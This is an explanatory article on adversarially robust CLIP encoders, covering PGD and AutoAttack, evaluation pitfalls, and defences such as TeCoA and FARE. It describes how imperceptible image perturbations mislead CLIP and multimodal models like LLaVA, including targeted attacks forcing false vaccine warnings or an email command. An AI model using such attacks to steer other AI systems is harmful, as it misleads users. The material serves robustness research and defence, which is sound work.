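# Adversarially robust CLIP and contrastive language-image vision encoders

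## What is CLIP, and how do small image changes mislead it?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), released by OpenAI in 2021, is a pair of neural networks that map images and texts into a shared space. The image encoder turns an image into a vector, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Training makes an image's embedding more similar to that of its own caption than to those of other images' captions. CLIP can sort photographs into categories for which it never had labelled examples, and many multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, use its image encoder to process images.

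Anyone who has the weights of CLIP's image encoder can alter a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to notice, so that the encoder's output no longer matches the picture. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial image. An adversarially robust CLIP has an image encoder that was given extra or different training to keep its output roughly the same under such changes.

### Learning from captions

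Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. They first trained a transformer to predict each caption word by word. It took three times as long to learn to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, as a simpler model that predicted only which words a caption contained. They then switched to predicting only which text belongs to which image, and efficiency improved another fourfold.

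In each training step, the two encoders turn a batch of N image-text pairs into N image embeddings and N text embeddings. CLIP then compares every image embedding with every text embedding using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This gives an N × N table with the true pairs on its diagonal. CLIP's training batches held 32,768 pairs, so each table had more than a billion entries.

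Write s(i,k) for the similarity of image i and text k, and τ for a positive number, the temperature. The loss for image i is

ℓ(i) = −log ( exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i,k)/τ) )

with the sum running over all N texts. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true caption, and it comes close to 1 only if the true pair's similarity stands well above all the others in its row. Each text has a matching loss, with the sum running over the images. CLIP's contrastive loss is the average of both kinds over the batch. Lowering it pulls matching pairs together and pushes the mismatched ones apart.

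The temperature τ sets how strongly a small difference in similarity affects the caption probabilities. Suppose the true caption scores 0.30 and a wrong one 0.25. At τ = 0.07, the starting value, the true caption is about twice as probable as the wrong one. At τ = 0.01, it is about 148 times as probable. CLIP learns τ along with its other weights, and Radford and colleagues kept it from falling below 0.01 because training otherwise became unstable.

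Most work on robustness uses the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP. It cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and outputs one vector for each patch and one for the whole image. The whole-image vector (the "class token") yields the embedding that CLIP compares with texts. Language models that use CLIP as their image encoder use the patch vectors.

### Classification by description

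A trained CLIP can classify images with no further training, which is known as zero-shot classification. The user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder turns each description into an embedding. The predicted class is the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's:

prediction = the k that maximises cos( φ(x), ψ(tₖ) )

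where φ is the image encoder, ψ the text encoder, x the image and tₖ the description of class k. The temperature drops out here, since it does not change which similarity is highest.

The wording of the descriptions affects CLIP's accuracy somewhat. A bare class name can be ambiguous. ImageNet includes both construction cranes and the birds called cranes, and "boxer" in a set of pet photographs means a dog. Bare names are also rare as captions on the web. Putting the name into "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 such templates added another 3.5 points. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on them.

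### Adversarial images and the perturbation budget

An adversarial image for this classifier is an image z that lies within a fixed distance of the original image x but has the highest similarity to a wrong class. The distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel value, so the condition is ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. Papers give ε as a fraction of the 0 to 255 scale used to store brightness.

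At ε = 4/255, an attacker can change a pixel value of 128 to anything from 124 to 132. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all, and the attacker can change all of them at once. Values near the ends of the scale have less room to move (a 2 can move only between 0 and 6). In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) judge changes of 2/255 completely imperceptible, but say that a user paying close attention could notice 4/255.

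The budget is a rough measure of whether two images look the same to a person. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can far exceed the budget, though nobody would notice the change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adopted this measure in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and called better notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for future research. Because the budget is exact, two laboratories can test against the same set of allowed images.

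### How an attacker finds the change

Random noise of this size rarely does much harm. The attacker needs a particular pattern, and the network's own gradient supplies it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, runs as follows when the target is CLIP's zero-shot classifier:

1. Start from the original image plus a little random noise within the budget.
2. Run the image through the encoder and compute the classification loss, which is high when the correct description gets a low probability. The text embeddings stay fixed.
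3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to each of the 150,528 pixel values, and keep only its sign: would raising this value increase the loss, or would lowering it?
4. Move every value a small step α, say 1/255, in the direction that increases the loss.
5. Bring back any value that has left the budget. At 4/255, a pixel that began at 128 and has climbed to 133 returns to 132.
6. Repeat from the second step, often 10 to 100 times.

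In symbols, one round is

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y) )

where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct class and Π for the return to the budget. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that answer instead, which makes it a targeted attack.

Such small steps suffice partly because their effects add up across all 150,528 values in the image. To a first approximation, moving every value by ε in whichever direction increases the loss raises it by ε times the sum of the gradient magnitudes. That sum can be large even if each magnitude is tiny.

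PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images, on networks for handwritten digits and small photographs. The runs ended in many places, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. Later attacks did improve on plain PGD, including APGD, which sets its own step size, so a robustness figure means little unless the attack used to measure it is also reported.

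All this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the target model's weights. The assumption holds for CLIP because OpenAI published its weights.

### From 73.1% to zero

Schlarmann and colleagues tested CLIP ViT-L/14 against such attacks on 13 zero-shot datasets, with subjects ranging from car models and flowers to satellite pictures. The model averaged 73.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% under two 100-step APGD attacks, which used imperceptible perturbations of up to 2/255. On STL-10, a set of ten everyday categories, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 0.0%. Accuracy rounded to zero on every dataset except a collection of sketches, where it was 0.1%.

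These results are much worse than guessing. In one of the 13 datasets, the task is only to tell whether a tissue image contains a tumour. A coin toss would be right about half the time, but CLIP under attack scored 0.0%. The attacker knows the right answer and changes the image to steer CLIP away from it, and the encoder has almost no resistance to this. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) report that the larger version of the model, which takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, also scored zero on ImageNet and five related test sets at 4/255.

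The original CLIP paper described the model as much more robust to natural shifts, such as a move from photographs to drawings, than supervised ImageNet models of equal accuracy. That robustness does not carry over to image changes computed to mislead the model. The contrastive loss also gives little reason to expect that it would, because it constrains the embeddings of the training images but not those of slightly altered copies.

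### Training against the attack

The main remedy is to bring those near-copies into training. Adversarial training attacks the current network at every step, and then updates the weights on the adversarial images instead of the originals. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem inside another:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of { max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) }

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ, within the budget, that makes the loss highest. The trainer then looks for weights that keep even that highest loss low, which is the outer minimisation. In practice, training alternates between the two on each batch, using PGD to search for δ and ordinary gradient descent to update the weights.

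If the inner maximum is small for an image, no attack within the budget can succeed on it. But PGD may not find the maximum, so a low training loss is good evidence of robustness but not proof. It also isn't evidence of robustness to attacks with larger budgets. In the 2017 experiments, under the strongest attacks tried, the trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Larger networks did better, apparently because a boundary that leaves a margin around every training image is more complicated than one that only separates the classes.

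Adversarial training requires much more computation than ordinary training because every PGD step adds a forward and backward pass through the network. Wang and colleagues put the usual overhead at five to ten times the computation of ordinary training, which for CLIP already covers hundreds of millions of pairs. Adversarial fine-tuning is appealing because it applies the method only briefly, to a CLIP model that has already been trained. The loss L can compare the adversarial image with class names or with the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, and this choice greatly affects what the encoder remains good for.

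### The encoder inside a language model

CLIP's vulnerability to small image changes affects more than classification, because other models use CLIP to process images. One is LLaVA, an open multimodal model that Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). In LLaVA, CLIP ViT-L/14 turns the picture into a grid of patch vectors Z. A trainable matrix W converts them into H = W·Z, vectors of the same size as the language model's word embeddings. The language model, Vicuna, receives these visual tokens in one sequence with the user's question. Training first adjusts W alone, on 595,000 captioned images, and then W and the language model together, on 158,000 instruction-and-answer examples. CLIP's weights stay frozen in both stages. The later LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP at 336 pixels and, according to *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy* (2026), replaces the matrix with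 a two-layer network.

OpenFlamingo (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) instead freezes both CLIP and the language model and adds new cross-attention layers to the language model. A small trainable network, the Perceiver resampler, first processes CLIP's patch vectors. In the cross-attention layers, the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image, so each text position takes in a weighted mixture of image features (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*).

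In both designs, the language model gets all its information about the picture through CLIP. If the patch vectors are wrong, no later component can check them against the pixels.

An attacker can therefore ignore the language model. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran PGD on the image encoder, pushing the patch vectors away from their original directions without using any question, caption or language model. The resulting images badly damaged both captioning and question answering in OpenFlamingo and two sizes of LLaVA. The paper also proves that, in the linear case, if the patch vectors change by at least Δ in total, the vectors that reach the language model change by at least σΔ, where σ is the smallest singular value of the connecting matrix W. As long as σ is above zero, the matrix cannot cancel the change. The evidence that the final answer also changes comes from the experiments,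 not the bound.

The attacker also doesn't need the exact system. Schlarmann and colleagues computed adversarial images on OpenFlamingo, at a budget of 4/255, and gave them to LLaVA. This is called a transfer attack because the images are computed without using the target. LLaVA's score on CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match human ones, fell from 115.5 to 25.5. When images computed on LLaVA were given to OpenFlamingo, its score fell from 79.7 to 8.3. The two systems share only the encoder, and their language models and connecting parts differ. Schlarmann and colleagues infer that even closed systems are vulnerable to transfer attacks. That seems right for a closed system that runs a public encoder unchanged, though both systems they tested were open. Using a larger budget, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed a single perturbation that could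 be added to arbitrary images to mislead CLIP encoders not used to compute it, as well as multimodal models built on such encoders.

Most multimodal language models still join a pre-trained encoder to a language model through a connector, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, October 2026). In the same month, Yang, Tang and colleagues used LLaVA's two-stage recipe to build 210 models from 70 encoders in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). The encoder is now often SigLIP, a successor to CLIP that replaces its softmax loss with a sigmoid one. Kimi 2.5 is among the open models that build on SigLIP, according to *Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026). Gemma-4 12B and Inkling instead feed image patches to the language model without a separate pre-trained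 encoder. This design removes the shared component from which an attack could transfer, but an attacker with the weights can still compute gradients back to the pixels.

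## How is robustness measured, and which figures can be compared?

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. No attack is sure to find the worst change within the perturbation budget, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make it much too high.

If researchers run several attacks, they should count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends. Suppose a model is right on every clean image, and two attacks each cause errors on a different 30% of the images. Robust accuracy is 70% under either attack alone, but only 40% when an image has to withstand both.

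### One method, one budget, seven results

The perturbation budget greatly affects robustness scores. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several fine-tuned CLIP models on 15 datasets with 20-step PGD. The model trained with TeCoA, a method that fine-tunes CLIP on class names, scored 38.9% at 1/255, 25.4% at 2/255 and 8.4% at 4/255. The budget can also change which method scores higher. PMG-FT, a method related to TeCoA, scored 0.8 points above it at 1/255 but 1.8 points below it at 4/255. Much of the work on zero-shot classification tests at 1/255, while work on multimodal language models mostly uses 2/255 to 8/255.

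Results can differ widely even at equal budgets. Schlarmann and colleagues introduced FARE, a label-free fine-tuning method, in *Robust CLIP*. Other researchers often use it as a baseline, including Su and Balogh (2025) in *ATAC*. All the figures below are average accuracies for FARE at a test budget of 4/255.

| Source | Image encoder | Training images and budget | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
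| Schlarmann and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet, 4/255 | APGD | 32.4% |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet, 4/255 | APGD | 21.9% |
| Dong and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet, 4/255 | PGD | 16.6% |
| Dong and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 13.4% |
| Dong and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 7.7% |
| Su and Balogh | ViT-B/32 | Tiny ImageNet, 4/255 | PGD | 4.1% |
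| Schlarmann and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet, 1/255 | APGD | 2.9% |

In Schlarmann and colleagues' work, using the larger encoder adds about 10 points, and training the smaller one at 4/255 instead of 1/255 adds 19. (A superscript 2 or 4 in a model's name, as in FARE⁴, gives the training budget.) Su and Balogh's baseline comes from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images, and does badly even against a ten-step attack, so a new defence looks much better compared with that baseline than it would compared with the ViT-L/14 model. The test sets also differ. Dong and colleagues include ImageNet in their average, although the models were trained on it, while Schlarmann and colleagues leave it out.

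Input resolution changes how many values the attacker can alter. An image at 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688, over twice as many as one at 224 by 224. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 pictures at their original 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves only 3,072. Some comparisons vary several of these factors at once. Wang and colleagues compared LLaVA using their own encoder, a larger H/14 model at 336 pixels, with versions built on fine-tuned OpenAI CLIP models, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the training method alone.

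Attacks are slow, so researchers usually run them on a sample. Schlarmann and colleagues used 1,000 images per dataset for classification and 500 for language models. With 1,000 images, chance can move an accuracy near 50% by about three points either way. For an average over 13 datasets, the margin is just under one point. In their test at 4/255, FARE⁴ scored 32.4% and TeCoA⁴ scored 31.9%, a gap too small to rank them.

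### APGD and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified the fixed step size of plain PGD as one of two main reasons it can overstate robustness. The loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so running more of them does not guarantee a strong attack. Their alternative, APGD, adjusts the step size as it runs. It starts at twice the perturbation budget and checks progress at set points, the first after 22% of the iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, APGD halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

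The other weakness is the usual cross-entropy loss. Write z(i) for the model's score for class i, p(i) for the resulting probability and y for the correct class. The gradient that the attacker follows is

∇CE = (p(y) − 1) ∇z(y) + Σ p(i) ∇z(i), summed over the wrong classes.

If the model is almost certain of the right answer, p(y) is close to 1 and every other p(i) is close to 0, so the gradient vanishes. The attack then has no direction to follow, even if a perturbation well within the budget would produce a wrong answer. Multiplying all scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any of the model's decisions. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing its scores by a constant made the same attack far more effective.

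CLIP already includes such a constant, because it divides similarities by a temperature of about 0.01. If the correct description's similarity to the image is 0.1 higher than that of the only other description, its probability is about 0.99995, which 16-bit arithmetic can round to exactly 1.

Croce and Hein therefore added a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −( z(y) − highest wrong score ) / ( highest score − third-highest score )

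A constant factor cancels out of the fraction. The loss becomes positive only when a wrong class scores higher than the right one. A targeted version of the loss pushes the prediction towards one chosen wrong class at a time.

AutoAttack combines four attacks: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the targeted DLR loss against nine wrong classes, FAB (also gradient-based), and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

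In work on CLIP, "AutoAttack" often means only part of the full AutoAttack suite. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) uses the name for only the two APGD attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues also ran only those two, and said so. On the two-class tumour dataset they ran only the first, because the second uses the DLR loss, which needs more than two classes.

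The choice of attack can change a study's conclusions as well as its scores. When Dong and colleagues tested TeCoA with perturbations of up to 1/255, moving from ViT-B to the larger ViT-L raised robust accuracy by 4.0 points under PGD, but by only 0.8 points under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack.

### Attacking captions and answers

A caption has no single correct wording, which makes a multimodal language model harder to test than a classifier. An attacker can make one reference caption very improbable and still get a different, equally accurate caption from the model. Schlarmann and colleagues built their attack around this problem and around the cost of running a language model thousands of times. For captioning it has two stages:

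1. Run APGD for 100 iterations in half precision (16-bit numbers) against each of the five human captions in turn. After each run, score the model's output with CIDEr, and drop the image from further attacks if its score is below 10 on the COCO dataset or 2 on Flickr30k. These thresholds are less than a tenth of LLaVA's normal score.
2. Attack the remaining images in single precision (32-bit numbers), which is slower but stronger. Start from the perturbation that did the most damage in the first stage, and use the caption that produced it.

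For question answering, the first stage uses the five most frequent human answers and drops an image once its score reaches zero. The second stage adds targeted attacks meant to make the model answer "Maybe" or "Word".

The earlier method of Schlarmann and Hein used one single-precision attack on every image. On 200 COCO images at 4/255, OpenFlamingo with the FARE⁴ encoder scored 55.6 CIDEr under that attack and 21.7 under the new one. With the original CLIP encoder, the score was already low at 2.9 and fell only to 1.1. The earlier attack therefore overestimated the robustness of the FARE⁴ encoder far more than that of the original, which exaggerated the benefit of the defence. The new attack also reduced the average running time from over five hours to 40 minutes.

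Attacks that aim for one exact output need many more iterations. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce six chosen strings, including false vaccine warnings and a command to send an email, on 25 images each. An attack succeeded only if the output contained the exact string. At 2/255, 59.3% of attempts against the original CLIP encoder succeeded with 500 iterations. The insult "You are too stupid" worked on all 25 images, but the email command worked on only seven. With 10,000 iterations, every attempt succeeded. A test that stopped at 500 iterations would therefore have made an undefended encoder appear to resist about two in five attacks.

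The same caution applies to a perfect result for a defence. Zero successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, even for the same attack.

### Reading one result closely

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested LLaVA with FARE⁴ on 500 COCO images. It scored 108.69 CIDEr on clean images and 48.55 at 8/255 under a single APGD attack, which ran in half precision for 100 iterations against one reference caption. Under the two-stage method, which they call APGD-Ensemble, it scored 17.91. With the same encoder, images and perturbation budget, changing the attack reduced the share of the clean score that LLaVA kept from 45% to 16%.

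The relative gap between encoders is also larger under the stronger ensemble attack. An adversarially pretrained CLIP-style encoder of the same size scored 80.96 under single APGD, about 1.7 times FARE's score, and 53.14 under the ensemble, about three times FARE's.

At 4/255, Malik and colleagues report 67.22 for FARE⁴ in LLaVA on COCO, while Schlarmann and colleagues originally reported 40.9. The higher figure does not show that FARE improved, because both the attacks and the encoders differ. Schlarmann and colleagues used the two-stage attack and trained FARE at 224 pixels. Malik and colleagues used single APGD and retrained FARE at 336 pixels with the official code, to match the CLIP encoder in their LLaVA. They warn that this retraining may make their results differ. FARE's clean score is also about six points higher than the original (108.7 against 102.4), but the undefended model's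 is higher by almost the same amount (121.3 against 115.5), so the difference in clean scores probably has little to do with robust training.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. For an encoder whose only defence is its training, an ordinary white-box attack is already close to adaptive, because the defence is in the weights and the gradient passes through them. Defences that add steps around the model take more care to test. If a step has no usable gradient, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation when computing gradients. If a step is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation.

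In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences. Almost all the original papers included adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues used known tools and simpler attacks to substantially reduce the accuracy of every defence. No single attack would have worked on all 13. They concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated, so even a full AutoAttack run does not replace it.

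A CLIP defence can score much higher under a standard attack than under one optimised against the defence itself. Su and Balogh's ATAC is a test-time defence that leaves the encoder's weights unchanged and corrects the embedding of each incoming image. Under standard PGD at 4/255, its accuracy averaged 76.7% on six datasets, but this fell to 7.2% when Su and Balogh optimised the attack through the whole defence. An earlier test-time defence, TTC, fell from 16.5% to 1.3% in the same comparison.

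In the first set of results, ATAC scored 91.8% on attacked CIFAR-10 images and 79.4% on clean ones. Accuracy under the strongest attack cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. Su and Balogh traced the discrepancy to the attack. Standard PGD pushes an embedding directly away from the correct class, which leaves a direction that ATAC can reverse. ATAC's average accuracy rose when they increased the attack budget to 127.5/255, but fell from 81% to 35% when they used targeted attacks instead.

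A defence's robustness score is provisional until the defence has been tested against adaptive attacks. The main evaluation in *FPT-Noise* (2025) assumes that attackers do not know the defence exists. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 60% robust accuracy at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255, but computes the attacks on undefended CLIP. Because accuracy barely changes as the budget grows sixteenfold, there is good reason to try an attack on the complete system.

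### A checklist for results tables

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers a longer checklist for testing defences, with the warning that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item. A reader comparing published figures can start with these questions:

- What were the training and test budgets?
- Which losses did the attack use, for how many iterations and at what precision? If the table says "AutoAttack", which of the four parts did the researchers run?
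- How did undefended CLIP do? At 1/255, ViT-B/32 averaged 7.2% under the PGD attack of Dong and colleagues but 0.3% under the APGD attacks of Schlarmann and colleagues. The datasets differ, but a high figure in this row suggests a weak attack.
- Do the rows share an encoder size, resolution and training set? Did the researchers retrain the baselines?
- Did the attacker's gradient pass through the complete defence?
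- Does robust accuracy ever exceed clean accuracy, or rise with the budget?
- How many images did the researchers attack, and is the gap between methods larger than the sampling error?

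## How does training on class names make CLIP robust?

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs, using written descriptions of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the targets. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2023) introduced both the method and the problem it addresses, zero-shot adversarial robustness, in *Understanding Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. They wanted a short round of training on one labelled dataset to protect CLIP on other datasets too, including those with classes absent from the fine-tuning data.

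Slides by Mao, Yang and Vondrick, *Identifying and Mitigating Bias and Threats in LLM*, illustrate the weakness with a picture of a stupa (a domed Buddhist monument) that CLIP classifies as a clock after changes of at most 1/255. Ordinary adversarial training can prevent such errors on the classes it covers, but it ruins CLIP's ability to recognise anything else. Mao and colleagues call this a catch-22, since recognising new classes is the main reason to use CLIP.

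### The loss and the training loop

For an adversarial image z whose correct class is y, the TeCoA loss is

ℓ(z, y) = −log ( exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ))/τ) )

where φ is the image encoder, ψ the text encoder, tₖ the description of class k and τ the temperature. The sum runs over all 1,000 classes. This is the image half of CLIP's original contrastive loss, with class descriptions in place of the captions in the batch. It is also the classification loss that a PGD attacker tries to raise, so the attack and the training work on the same quantity in opposite directions.

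Schlarmann and colleagues write the formula without τ, but the scaling matters. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so with τ = 1 and 1,000 classes the loss could never fall below about 4.9, even if the cosine were 1 for the right description and −1 for all the others.

The training loop has five steps:

1. Put each class name into a template such as "This is a photo of a {}" and compute its text embedding. The text encoder stays frozen, so this happens only once.
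2. Take a batch of labelled ImageNet images.
3. Run PGD on each image to raise the loss. The original recipe takes two steps of 1/255 within a budget of 1/255.
4. Compute the loss on the resulting adversarial images and update the image encoder's weights to lower it.
5. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated encoder. The original recipe passes over ImageNet ten times.

Freezing the text encoder preserves CLIP's original embedding of every description, including descriptions of classes outside ImageNet. Training both encoders could lower the loss by moving the 1,000 ImageNet class embeddings apart, which would change the embeddings of other descriptions unpredictably.

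### A worked example

Suppose there are only three classes and τ is 0.01. The clean image has a cosine similarity of 0.30 to the correct description, "stupa", and lower similarities to the other two. An attack lowers the similarity to "stupa" and raises the similarity to one of the others.

| Class | Clean cosine | Clean probability | Attacked cosine | Attacked probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
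| Stupa (correct) | 0.30 | 99.3% | 0.22 | 0.7% |
| Clock | 0.25 | 0.7% | 0.27 | 99.2% |
| Volcano | 0.20 | 0.005% | 0.20 | 0.1% |

The loss is about 0.007 for the clean image and 5.0 for the attacked one, although no cosine has moved by more than 0.08.

To see what the training step corrects, write s(k) for the similarity to class k and p(k) for its probability. The gradient of the loss is

∂ℓ/∂s(k) = p(k)/τ for a wrong class, and (p(y) − 1)/τ for the correct one.

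For the attacked image, this gives −99.3 for "stupa", +99.2 for "clock" and +0.1 for "volcano". Gradient descent moves against these signs, so the update pulls the image's embedding towards the stupa description, pushes it away from the clock description almost as strongly, and hardly affects its similarity to "volcano". On the clean image, the gradients for "stupa" and "clock" are −0.67 and +0.67, nearly 150 times smaller. The model already classifies clean images with confidence, so training on them would do very little here.

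Suppose a few updates bring the attacked image's cosines to 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20. The loss falls to 0.13 and the prediction is correct again. But another pattern of pixel changes may still fool the updated encoder, so the next round needs a new attack.

The loss in this example depends on the gap between the image's similarity to the correct class and its similarity to the closest wrong one. *TIMA* (2024), a later method for the same problem, defines the logit margin as the similarity to the most confusing wrong class minus the similarity to the correct one. The attack moves this margin from −0.05 to +0.05. Once training brings it back to about −0.05, the loss has almost no gradient. TeCoA thus trains the encoder to keep the image slightly more similar to the right ImageNet description than to the other 999, and does little else to constrain the embedding.

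### Why descriptions transfer better than labels

Standard adversarial training uses one-hot labels, which are lists with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. These labels contain no information about what the classes mean, so "tabby cat" is as far from "tiger cat" as from "fire engine". A class outside the list has no label.

A classifier trained this way usually has an output layer with one adjustable weight vector per class, and scores an image by taking the dot product of its embedding with each vector. If training rotated all the image embeddings and weight vectors together, the scores and the one-hot loss would stay the same, so the loss does not prevent such a rotation. But the text embeddings would not rotate, so CLIP's zero-shot classifier would compare images with descriptions that no longer match them. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of these defences,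 likewise attributes the loss of zero-shot ability to the broken alignment between images and text.

TeCoA replaces the adjustable weight vectors with fixed text embeddings, so the encoder can no longer freely rotate its output without raising the loss. The poster *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context* (Mao and Yang, 2023) attributes the transfer to new tasks to the structure of language.

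A little algebra shows how that could work. Write the text embedding of a new class as a weighted sum of ImageNet class embeddings:

t(new) = Σ a(k) t(k)

The image's similarity to the new description is then the same weighted sum of its similarities to the ImageNet descriptions. If an attack can change each ImageNet similarity by at most δ, it can change the similarity to the new description by at most δ · Σ |a(k)|. A dog breed missing from ImageNet probably needs only small weights, because many listed breeds have similar descriptions. A description that differs from ImageNet's in an unusual direction may need large positive and negative weights, and small changes can then add up to a large one. This argument is only a rough guide, because TeCoA controls the margin between classes and not each similarity separately, but it suggests that robustness should transfer best to classes that resemble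 ImageNet's.

### How much robustness transfers

Mao and colleagues report an average gain in robust accuracy of over 31 points on ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Foundation Models*, a public challenge based on the paper, list these averages for CLIP ViT-B/32:

| Defence | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
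|---|---|---|
| None | 6.57% | 64.56% |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 10.62% | 18.49% |
| TeCoA with visual prompt tuning | 32.00% | 53.00% |
| TeCoA with fine-tuning | 38.18% | 55.97% |

Standard adversarial fine-tuning costs 46 points of clean accuracy and adds only four points of robustness. A model that gets just 18% of unaltered images right has little accuracy left to protect. TeCoA gains 31.6 points of robustness for 8.6 points of clean accuracy. (Mao and Yang's poster puts the average gain at 24%, without explaining the difference, but the challenge figures support the higher number.)

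The attack seems fairly weak, since it left undefended CLIP with 6.57% accuracy. But the gain persists under stronger attacks. Under Schlarmann and colleagues' APGD attacks at 1/255 on 13 zero-shot datasets, the original TeCoA model kept 38.2% accuracy, compared with 0.3% for undefended CLIP. Clean accuracy fell more on these datasets, by 13.8 points, partly because the average leaves out ImageNet.

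TeCoA's test procedure has lasted as well: Dong and colleagues still followed much the same one in 2026.

### Fine-tuning or visual prompt tuning

Mao and colleagues compared two ways of adapting CLIP. Fine-tuning updates the weights of the image encoder. Visual prompt tuning leaves those weights unchanged and learns extra input that the encoder processes along with every image. The example command in their code adds 100 learned tokens to the 49 patch vectors that ViT-B/32 makes from a 224 by 224 pixel image.

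Prompt tuning gave better zero-shot robustness than fine-tuning without text guidance, but fine-tuning did better with it. A likely reason is that a one-hot loss pulls the image embeddings away from the text embeddings, and prompt tuning does less damage because it can change the model less. When the loss keeps images near their descriptions, fine-tuning's greater freedom to change the model becomes useful.

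With the TeCoA loss, prompt tuning gave clean accuracy three points lower than fine-tuning and robust accuracy six points lower. Prompt tuning leaves CLIP's weights intact, but it still changes the embeddings because the learned tokens affect how the encoder processes every image.

### Training data, attack steps and budget

Mao and colleagues describe their training set, ImageNet, as small. Its 1.28 million images equal about 0.3% of the number of image-text pairs OpenAI used to train CLIP. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) still counts the need for this much data as a drawback.

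A smaller dataset may also have fewer classes, so the loss uses fewer descriptions. Tiny ImageNet, which some later studies use, has 100,000 images in 200 classes. Settings chosen on it may not suit the full ImageNet dataset. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that one later text-guided method, developed on Tiny ImageNet, performed worse when trained on ImageNet with the same setup.

Schlarmann and colleagues also retrained TeCoA with a different recipe: ten PGD steps instead of two, two passes over ImageNet instead of ten, and the AdamW optimiser instead of SGD. Both recipes spend 20 attack steps on each training image. These are the results for ViT-B/32, trained at 1/255:

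| Test | Original recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 54.6% | 70.3% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 35.8% | 53.2% |
| 13 zero-shot datasets, clean | 50.3% | 53.1% |
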